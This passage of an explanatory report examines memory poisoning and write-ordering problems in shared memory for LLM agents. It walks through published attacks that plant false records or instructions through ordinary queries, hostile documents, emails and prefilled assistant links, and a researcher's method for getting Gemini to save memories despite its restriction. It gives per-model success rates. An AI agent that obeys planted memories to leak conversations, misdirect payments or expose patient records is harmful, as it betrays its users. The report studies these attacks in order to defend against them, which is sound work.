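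A normal prompt injection has to work while the hostile text is in the agent's context. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that a planted fact may take effect weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with." It can also take effect many times, since it may influence every task that retrieves the record.

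An attacker can also help a planted record outlast honest errors by choosing a claim that contradicts nothing in the store. AGM revision, last-write-wins and evidence weighing all replace a record only when something conflicts with it, so a planted record can stay indefinitely if nothing ever contradicts it.

### From database access to ordinary requests

The attack in *AgentPoison* (2024) required direct write access to an agent's memory or knowledge base. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against three agents, which drove cars, answered questions and handled health records, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. But someone who can write to a company's database has many other ways to do harm.

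Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user could plant records in an agent's memory. Their attack, MINJA, only requires sending requests to an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The agent stores past requests with its reasoning and uses similar ones as examples when it handles new requests. In the health-records test, the planted examples taught the agent that one patient's data was filed under another patient's ID. A later user who asked for the first patient's prescription could then get the second patient's. Across the agents tested, 98.2% of attempts to plant records succeeded, and the planted records produced the intended faulty reasoning 76.8% of the time.

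Those rates are probably higher than they would be in current products. In this attack, the attacker is the user who makes the request and also gives the feedback that decides whether the agent stores it. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks assumed a store keeps every input, whereas real memory systems select what seems important and often drop or split up the planted text. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites a January 2026 study of health-records agents that also considered MINJA's conditions idealised.

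A preference for recent records would help this attacker, who can always send another request. So would a majority vote among the retrieved records, because the attacker can plant several that resemble the request they expect. Limiting which subjects a user's records can cover would work better, since one user's requests shouldn't establish where another patient's data is. Deleting everything the attacker wrote would still leave derived records in place. If the victim accepts the wrong answer, the agent may store it as a successful example from the victim's own session.

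### Planting a memory through a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who never contact the assistant. The attacker controls only a document, such as a web page or a code repository, that a user later asks the assistant to read. The attacker tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant.

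The study paired documents with 700 planted memories, 500 about the user's preferences, beliefs or character and 200 about actions, such as where to upload exported files. The first two columns of figures show how often models that manage their own memory saved these false memories. The last column shows how often an action memory, once retrieved for a related task, changed what the agent did.

| Model | Preference memory saved | Action memory saved | Action memory used |
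|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to save the action memories, but it still acted on them more than half the time once they were in the store. Checking memories before they are saved therefore can't be the only protection. The software around the model also affects what gets saved. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a rival product's memory set-up.

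Planted records mostly affected later tasks that were related to them. A separate memory manager retrieved the record 94% to 98% of the time when the task was related to the planted action, and 13% to 18% of the time when it was unrelated. Across saving, retrieval and use, attacks on related tasks succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for preferences and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. Attacks on unrelated tasks never succeeded more than 5% of the time. These results suggest that the main danger is to the tasks the attacker had in mind, although security companies often warn that a planted memory will affect unrelated work. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that relies on related tasks. A single email plants a memory that stays dormant until the user discusses a subject such as money or health, and then leaks what they say.

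Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the live websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked in the laboratory, so these results show that they carry over to real products but don't measure how often a new attack would work. Instructing models to ignore memory requests in documents helped some of them a great deal. With one set of instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved only 6.2% of false preferences, but it saved 64.6% when the attack was adapted to those instructions. Simpler instructions combined with markers around untrusted text kept Kimi's rate at about 3% under both attacks, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved more than half of the false preferences.

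Suppose the planted memory is that the user wants exported files sent to an outside address. If the store has nothing on the subject, every revision rule admits the record because there is no conflict to resolve. If the user had earlier asked to keep files inside the company, last-write-wins would replace the true preference with the planted one. A later correction from the user would remove the planted record under the same rule, but the user has to find out about it first. Limits based on origin don't depend on the user finding out, because they don't allow content from a document to be stored as the user's preference.

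### Originals and copies

Deleting the planted record may not be enough, because copies of its instruction may remain in other records. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed single planted instructions through long sequences of tasks, such as answering emails and making bank payments. They added the instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent work normally with one of five memory systems. At each later session, they checked whether the agent retrieved the original record, a copy, or both. A copy is any record that came to contain all or part of the instruction after the first session, for example when the agent obeyed it and stored an account of what it had done.

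The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna, after another model had tuned the planted text to each memory system. Graphiti is the open-source engine behind Zep.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the instruction | Share of those retrievals that included a copy | Later tasks where the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 37% | 9% |
| Letta | 72% | 54% | 46% |
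| Mem0 | 72% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | 93% | 52% | 30% |

If an operator had deleted the original just before each of these retrievals, a copy would still have reached the agent in 37% to 63% of them. Deleting the original sooner would leave fewer copies, but the operator would have to find it sooner. A language model judged which records carried the instruction, so the exact shares are uncertain.

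A test that ends after the first session would underestimate the attack. With A-MEM, the agent obeyed the tuned instruction 19% of the time in the session where it first appeared and on 44% of later tasks. Checking whether the instruction was stored is also a poor way to judge harm, because searches may not return it. Graphiti kept some form of the instruction in every run, but its searches return short facts extracted from the text, and in one banking run those facts left the instruction out.

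In longer sequences that mixed several kinds of work, the agent obeyed the instruction less often as sessions passed in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, where the agent still obeyed on about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta puts a core memory into every prompt. When the store already held about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate dropped to zero, and the other systems' rates fell to between 1.5% and 5.3% of later tasks. Even so, the agent obeyed at least once in 45% of the sequences with Memora.

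Planted records therefore seem to fade mainly because other records crowd them out of the search results. None of these experiments tested a record weeks after it was planted, and most stores would not remove a record just because it was old. Crowding may also do little to protect a supplier's account number, because few other records compete with it and a payment agent looks it up by name.

### How a planted record reaches other agents

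Companies often give each agent a private memory as well as access to a shared one. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term memory-link poisoning for attacks that spread between agents through these stores. One agent saves a false lesson in its private memory, the system later promotes it to the shared store, and another agent retrieves it for a different task. The two agents may never have exchanged a message, so a monitor that checks only messages between agents would miss the attack.

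The MAPLE-Guard defence checks a record when an agent writes or retrieves it, when the system promotes it to the shared store, and when another agent reuses it. It scores each record's risk from its source, history and any suspicious phrases, and a record derived from a risky one inherits part of that risk. The risk limit is stricter for promotion than for retrieval, which makes sense because a shared record can mislead more agents.

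Xiong and colleagues compared these four checks with a filter that used the same scores only at retrieval. On a simplified test of choosing actions in apps, the full set raised the rate of successful defence from 65.0% to 88.4% and cut the damage rate from retrieved records from 21.6% to 0.1%. The comparison is fair because only the placement of the checks changed. But the system learned which records to distrust by checking agents' answers against the benchmark's correct ones, and a payment agent has no such correct answers to check against. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, which relies partly on fixed lists of phrases.

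One of those lists could work against D because it covers phrases that assert a record's own reliability, such as a claim that somebody has validated it. Under the published rules, one such phrase is enough to quarantine a record that came from a tool, unless the store already rates the record as highly trusted. D's note that it confirmed 6135 with the registry might well qualify. C's bare 9020 could avoid quarantine because it includes no claim of a check. This is another reason to keep the details of a check in separate fields that ordinary software fills in.

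### Demonstrations and real attempts

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has demonstrated memory attacks on several products. In September 2024 he made ChatGPT remember that its user was 102 years old, and according to Techzine, chatbot developers then restricted how their products save long-term memories. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he later got past such a restriction in Google's Gemini, which generally wouldn't save memories while it was processing an untrusted document. He hid text in a document that made Gemini save false facts about the user only after the user had replied to its summary of the document. Gemini then treated the save as something the user had asked for.

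Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024. Google rated it "low likelihood and low impact" but did not rule out a fix. The attack requires the user to read a hostile document and continue the conversation, and Gemini shows a notice whenever it saves a memory. But Google's own guidance on agent security warns that malicious data in an agent's memory can lead to "persistent attacks".

If the user had already saved their real age, a last-write-wins rule would have replaced it with the false one. A rule that favours facts the user has confirmed would also have helped the attacker, because the user's reply looked like confirmation. Rehberger recommends asking users before saving anything. The question would have to show the exact fact to be of much use, as Louck's single-use approvals show the exact payment.

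OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a more serious case, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that Cisco found and named MemoryTrap. If a developer copied a code repository and agreed to install packages that the agent noticed were missing, hostile content from the project could reach the agent's persistent memory and global settings. It could then affect the agent's behaviour in other projects, even after a restart. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that user memories are no longer part of the system prompt, the text in which a developer gives a model its standing instructions.

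After Anthropic's change, a memory may still be false, but it no longer has the authority of an instruction from the developer. No revision rule would have done this, since hostile instructions in a memory file needn't contradict anything else in it. The change doesn't by itself delete text already planted on a developer's machine, or undo altered settings and code that the agent wrote while following that text.

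These were all demonstrations by researchers. The clearest evidence of use outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft (2026), whose researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant promotional memories. Most were behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which also told the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and tools for building such links were freely available.

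Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many succeeded. It found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

Promotional memories are difficult for every theory of revision to handle. "This company is a trusted source" doesn't contradict any fact in the store, and probably no registry lookup could refute it. If two rivals both plant a claim to be the best supplier, last-write-wins keeps the claim from whichever link the user clicked last. A store that counts repetitions favors the company with the most buttons, much as the flood of false reports defeated majority voting in the Nous simulation. In a shared memory, another agent might use the recommendation to write a shortlist of suppliers,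 which would remain after the original memory was deleted.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant

The security company Forcepoint attracted press coverage in August 2026 with an account of a poisoned travel assistant. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines an assistant that reads a travel advice page with hidden text naming a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company. Faizan labels the example a concept, although a Forcepoint marketing page promises "Working Exploits, Not Theory". The accompanying program contains no language model, and its vulnerable "agent" looks for keywords and repeats what it has stored. Pulipaka and colleagues' results make the scenario plausible, but it adds no evidence about how often such an attack would work.

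Faizan's proposed defence takes a clear position on overwriting. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system keeps the old one in use and holds the new one until a user confirms it. Each new memory also gets a risk score:

- 40 points if it contradicts an existing memory
- 30 if it contains wording meant to influence future behaviour
- 30 if it introduces a contact or company that the organisation hasn't dealt with before
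- 20 if it changes sensitive information, such as bank details

The source's reputation also matters, though Faizan gives no figures for it. Considering reputation would have stopped the fake travel company, particularly if the memory store already named the real provider.

In the supplier example, D's 6135 gets 60 points before its source counts, 40 for contradicting A's record and 20 for concerning bank details. If the store had been empty when C read the web page, 9020 would have got only 20. The rule therefore protects whichever record came first, as credibility-limited revision does, so a planted record that arrives early is protected from later corrections. Asking a person is still a sensible precaution for bank details, but it would work better if the store blocked payments to the old account until that person answers, since a contradiction is a reason to doubt both numbers.

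### OWASP's advice and the trouble with rollback

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its first list for AI agents in December 2025, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced. Memory and context poisoning is the sixth entry. A co-lead of that entry, who wrote the account of MemoryTrap, argues that anything an agent keeps and reuses deserves as much scrutiny as its passwords or the code it runs. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary, lists these defences:

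- checking content before storing it
- separating the memories of different users and customers
- scoring records by provenance
- letting unverified records decay
- having a person review high-risk uses of memory

Separate memories would have stopped MINJA, which depends on users sharing one store, but they give up much of the benefit of shared memory. Decay is the only item on the list that removes a planted record nobody has noticed. It works only if copies keep the original's date. Otherwise, each time an agent rewrites the record, the copy gets a new date and can outlast the original. Decay also removes true records that nobody has checked.

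AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends checking for tampering every time an agent reads its memory and keeping a history that nobody can edit. The check would catch an intruder who changed 4471 to 9020 in the database, but not C's record, which C wrote itself and nobody has altered since. The history is more useful in that case because it shows when the bad record arrived and what agents did afterwards.

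An operator who discovers the poisoning late may want to restore the whole store to an earlier date. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* reports that OWASP's Agent Memory Guard can return a store to a known good state, and that it caught 92.5% of the bad operations in its published tests. The great advantage of rollback is that it removes every copy made since the chosen date, including copies that nobody linked to the original.

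But restoring an earlier version of the store also removes everything else written since. Suppose the company finds out in July that C's web page was fraudulent and rolls the store back to 9 April, the day before C read it. This removes the 9020 record and any plan or lesson based on it, but also D's registry check from 2 June. The store again lists 4471 as the current account, and if the supplier moved to 6135 in May, the next payment goes to an account it no longer uses. With good provenance, the operator could instead withdraw C's record and everything derived from it, and keep D's. Without it, the operator would have to check every record written since 9 April before putting any back.

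## Which write came later, and when two agents count as two witnesses

A company that rolls its store back to an earlier date, or treats the newest record as current, needs its records in the right order. But when several agents write at their own pace, records can arrive in a different order than the agents learned the information. Agreement is also harder to interpret in a group, because two agents that report the same account number may have checked it separately, or one may have copied the other.

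### Three dates for one record

Zep tracks when a fact became true and when the store recorded it. With several agents, it also matters when an agent observed the fact. Suppose agent C reads the web page on 10 April, as before, but in the middle of a long task. It waits for a manager's approval and doesn't save its notes until 3 June, the day after D checked the registry.

| Account | True from | Agent saw it | Store received it |
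|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 1 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| 9020 | Never | 10 April | 3 June |
| 6135 | 1 May | 2 June | 2 June |

Last-write-wins goes by the last column, so 9020 becomes current and replaces 6135, which D got from a registry check 53 days after C read the page. Choosing the latest observation would keep 6135, but that rule isn't safe either, because an agent can read an old page today. The payment agent needs the first date, which C's page doesn't give.

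The choice of date can decide which record is kept, even under a rule that weighs evidence. Jlassi and colleagues average their scores for recency, evidence and track record, each between 0 and 1, and recency halves every 24 hours by default. Suppose both agents have a neutral track record of 0.5, and the evidence scores are 0.9 for D's database lookup and 0.75 for C's document. If C's record arrives 24 hours after D's, D's record scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3, or 0.63. If C's record is dated 3 June, its recency is 1, so it scores 0.75 and replaces D's. If it is dated 10 April, its recency is almost 0, so it scores 0.42 and D's record stays.

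Agents aren't a dependable source of dates. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a test of three coding agents, found that a forged date in a file had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents got the date from the computer. When a tool returned a forged time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. The store's software can record when an entry arrived, but only the program that fetched the page can reliably record when it was read.

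### Order without clocks

Clocks on different computers also disagree. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that doesn't use clocks. Event a happened before event b if:

- the same agent did a and then b;
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt; or
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

In a shared memory, writing a record and later reading it are equivalent to sending and receiving a message, so A's record happened before B's plan. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, whatever their timestamps. C's reading of the page and D's registry check are concurrent because neither agent had seen the other's work.

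Each record carries a version vector, which counts the writes its author had seen from each writer, including the new write. One record supersedes another if none of its counters is lower and at least one is higher. If each record has at least one higher counter, neither author had seen the other's write, and the store has a conflict.

| Write | Counters for A, C, D |
|---|---|
| A writes 4471 | 1, 0, 0 |
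| D has seen 4471 and writes 6135 | 1, 0, 1 |
| C has seen only 4471 and writes 9020 | 1, 1, 0 |
| D sees both numbers and writes 6135 again | 1, 1, 2 |

C's late write can't overwrite D's check here, because the second and third rows conflict. The fourth row supersedes all the earlier ones. But if C had read D's record before writing 9020, the counters on C's write would have been 1, 1, 1, and the web page's number would have replaced the registry's. The vector records what a writer had seen but doesn't measure the quality of its evidence.

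### Conditional writes, open conflicts and single owners

A store with only one copy of its data needs only one version number per record. In a conditional write, an agent names the version it means to replace, and the store refuses the write if that version is no longer current. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, which does this for files. When STORM rejects a write, it returns the current text, the changes since the agent last read it, and the names of any other files that have changed since the agent read them. If C had read version 1 of the account record and D had since written version 2, C would learn about 6135 before it could save 9020.

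C could still try again with version 2, and it would probably succeed, because STORM briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent to stop two agents from blocking each other forever. The check guarantees that C has the newer record when it decides.

STORM also checks whether the other files an agent read have changed. If the account changed while B was drafting its plan, STORM would reject the plan, even though nobody else had touched the plan's file.

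Few tools make this check. In *Ring-0 by Default*, only Claude Code's own writing tool refused a write based on an outdated read. The equivalent tools in OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini overwrote edits made since the read, as did all three agents when they wrote through the command line. But in all 99 valid runs with real models, such edits survived because the agents reread the file or only added to it. Another agent can still write between the rereading and the save.

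Another remedy is to keep both values as an open conflict. According to Jlassi and colleagues, Amazon's Dynamo database exposes conflicting versions to applications, although in practice it resolves them by last-write-wins. Their own system leaves the existing record active when two scores are nearly equal and stores the new one as pending, so arrival order still matters. Submitting the same writes one at a time always left the store in the same state. Submitting them all at once did so in 30% of runs on one workload and never on two others. The system lost no records, but the active one varied, so a store should probably block payments while such a conflict is open.

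Leaving conflicts open also means someone else has a lot of them to resolve. On 495 questions with conflicting sources, last-write-wins chose a wrong answer over an available right one 54 times, compared with four times for the cautious rule. But the cautious rule decided only 102 cases and got 43 right, while last-write-wins got 170 right.

A third option is to give each field a single owner. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) cites Memory-R1, in which one manager agent makes all the changes to memory. An accounts agent with sole control of the supplier's number would receive reports from both C and D and could ask when each agent observed the number it reported. If it applied the reports in the order they arrived, it would reproduce last-write-wins.

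Even if each agent writes only to its own part, an agent can still act on outdated information it read from another's. In an example from *CoAgent* (2026), one agent repairs a faulty setting on a live service while another configures a test version that should match it. The second agent read the setting before the repair, so it copies the faulty one.

Agents can also read a store halfway through a change. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, sent about 20 requests a second to Cognee, a memory system, while it was updating. Between 1.7% and 2.4% of responses paired a claim with source text from a different version, as if a payment agent saw 6135 with the old contract as its source. Either a lock or a check that the version hadn't changed during the read removed the problem. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a system that numbers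 each write on acceptance, so C's late write would still get the highest number. The system makes readers wait for earlier writes to finish, but lets them proceed after five seconds even if those writes are unfinished.

### Khan's five levels of consistency

As late as March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* observed that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, proposed a hierarchy three months later. Khan splits each operation into reading, generating and writing. The middle phase can take minutes, far longer than a typical database transaction, and other agents may change the data in the meantime. Each level rules out one more kind of failure:

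| Level | Failure newly ruled out | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | |
| L1 | Stale generation | B drafts a plan from 4471, D records 6135, and B then saves the plan |
| L2 | Causal cascade | The system cancels A's write but keeps B's plan, which relied on it |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | An agent orders an account change and then a payment, and the software pays first |
| L4 | Phantom tool | Someone withdraws the payment tool while an agent is planning to use it |

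Formally, stale generation occurs when agent i reads a record that another agent j then changes before i writes:

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

The value that i read must also differ from the one that j wrote.

Khan acknowledges that database researchers already knew most of these failures in other forms, and that the levels could come in any of 24 orders. The machine-checked proof is new. The proof checker Verus verified 274 statements, which together show that the detectors find what the definitions describe and that each level is achievable and stricter than the one below. Khan also reproduced a real lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and proved that the fix works.

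The software for L2 prevented causal cascades in all 120 live sessions in which a supervising agent retracted a plan. Khan has tested L3 and L4 only without live models. Preventing stale generation took fewer tokens than people often assume. Checking for changes before saving added about 8% to token use on one workload, while locking records used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan designed the workloads at the two extremes, so these figures don't show how common it is in practice.

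Even L4 permits C's late write in one plausible case, where C read the web page but never opened the account record. The definition of stale generation covers only records that an agent read before writing, so the detector has no outdated read to find, and 9020 can replace 6135 without violating any of the levels. Conditional writes help here because C has to name the current version, which requires looking it up first.

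### What three matching reports are worth

Suppose one of two account numbers is correct and both are equally likely. An agent that is right 80% of the time reports the first. That report is four times as likely if the first number is correct as if it is wrong (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds in its favor become 4 to 1. Three independent reports of that number from agents this accurate raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If all three agents repeated the same page, the second and third reports add nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

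Even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is one chance in ten that all three agents read the same page. The probability of three matching reports is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.541 if the number is right, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.027 if it is wrong. The odds fall from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

Agents can also make the same mistake without copying, because their models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average,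 compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.391 on one set of language questions, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent voters would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

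People often disagree on the kind of questions Kohli used, while reading digits from a registry is much more clear-cut. Shared errors are a bigger worry when agents judge what a contract clause means. None of these studies tested the newest models, but Kim and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect better models to make more independent errors.

Shared memory is another source of agreement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents that could read and add to a common store. Teams using Claude Opus 5 produced 8.3 claims per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't. They wrote about as many false records either way, 28 and 27 across 60 runs. Reading the store therefore mostly led the agents to agree more with claims they already had.

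### Telling an echo from a second witness

Provenance can expose some of this dependence. In *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026), each record has a key computed from its content and lists the keys of its parents and all earlier ancestors. An agent keeps the keys of everything it has written. When a record arrives, the agent looks for its own keys among the ancestors, and a match means the claim derives at least partly from its own work. If another agent repeats 4471 after reading B's plan, A can see that the report doesn't corroborate A's record.

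D gets no such warning, because it wrote neither record. To spot the dependence, D would have to compare the two records' ancestors with each other. The stored lists make this possible, but the published check doesn't do it. The check can also cause real corroboration to be discounted. If D reads A's record and then confirms 4471 with the bank, its report descends from A's record but contains new evidence. That evidence is visible only if the store lists the bank's response as a separate parent.

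The protocol runs in Xu's one-person company, where three agents used it to produce training data. All three ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so records with separate ancestors could still share the model's mistakes. Xu reports three observations from this work, but none of them measures how many echoes the check catches. One of the paper's two sample records is listed as its own parent because of a bug that Xu has since fixed.

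Li and colleagues tested stores that have to identify copies from the text. Policies that require two independent sources rejected every word-for-word copy of a false claim. They usually accepted a reworded copy, and an agent that could see only the store then repeated the false claim in about two thirds of runs. These policies also accepted only 5% to 13% of true claims. Accepting only authoritative sources worked much better, but when the researchers labelled a reworded copy as an official register document, the agent repeated the false claim 70% of the time.

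The researchers also gave one policy perfect information about which sources were copies. It rejected all the copies, reworded or not, but when a false claim had a second, independent source, it accepted the claim 95% of the time, since two honest witnesses can each be wrong. The policy also rejected copies of true claims. A copied claim may well be correct even though it has only one source.

Provenance recorded inside a store can't show that two websites took their text from the same press release, or that a bank's registry and a company's supplier list were filled in from the same form. The rule that two trusted parties must confirm a payment has the same weakness. Agents may also leave out provenance links. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agents running on Qwen never declared that they had used a shared record.

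*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats provenance as partial evidence. Its system, CAMA, estimates which memories depend on each other for the question at hand, and searches for more evidence if it finds too few independent sources. When copies of a wrong claim outnumbered the evidence for the right one, CAMA answered correctly 71.2% of the time, compared with 33.5% for majority voting. Without provenance links, CAMA's accuracy was 63.4%. The researchers made the copies by paraphrasing and summarising, so copies in a memory store in actual use may be harder to recognise.

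Sending doubtful cases to people is safer but creates a lot of review work. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested a cautious policy on 120 candidate records from their own projects. Of the records it accepted, 3.2% were unsafe to store, but it sent 69% of the candidates to a person. A simpler policy, which sent a person every claim whose sources weren't independent, was almost as safe, at 3.3%, and sent 49% to review. Reviewers also examined 133 candidates from outside coding agents and found none that was safe to store automatically.

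### Merging the beliefs of peers

Belief merging, unlike revision, treats its sources equally. Konieczny and Pino Pérez published its standard rules in 2002 and reviewed the field in *Logic Based Merging* (2011). The inputs are the agents' beliefs and a set of constraints that the result must respect, such as the rule that a supplier has only one account. If the beliefs and constraints are all compatible, the result contains them all. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) explains that merging favours neither agent when two disagree. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so a write that arrives late has the same effect as one that arrives on time.

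Most merging methods measure how far each possible outcome is from each agent's beliefs. Suppose two agents record that a supplier wants euros, monthly invoices and morning deliveries, while a third records dollars, weekly invoices and afternoon deliveries. The distance between an outcome and an agent's record is the number of these three preferences on which they differ.

| Outcome | Distances from the three agents | Total |
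|---|---|---|
| All settings from the first two agents | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| One setting from the third agent | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Two settings from the third agent | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| All settings from the third agent | 3, 3, 0 | 6 |

A majority operator picks the result with the smallest total distance, which is the first row. An arbitration operator picks a result that isn't too far from any agent's beliefs. A standard arbitration operator compares the largest distances first, then the next largest. It selects the second row, but that doesn't settle which setting to change.

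The input is a multiset, a collection in which repeats count, so copying a record can change the result. *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic* (2013) defines majority operators as those whose result will imply any set of beliefs if the input contains enough copies of it. In the example, two copies of the third agent's record are enough to make the last row win under majority. The arbitration result moves only from the second row to the third, and no number of copies could move it further, because the last row would leave the first two agents at a distance of 3.

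Bank account numbers don't allow such a compromise. If A, C and D each report a different number, both operators only narrow the account to one of the three. If the store also counts B's copy of A's number, both return A's number, 4471. Removing the copy restores the tie, but the store still needs a reason to prefer the registry. Merging doesn't provide one, because it is meant for cases with "no strict precedence" among the sources, as *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (2018) puts it. It is better suited to combining three agents' impressions of a supplier's preferences than to resolving a contradiction between a web page and a bank.
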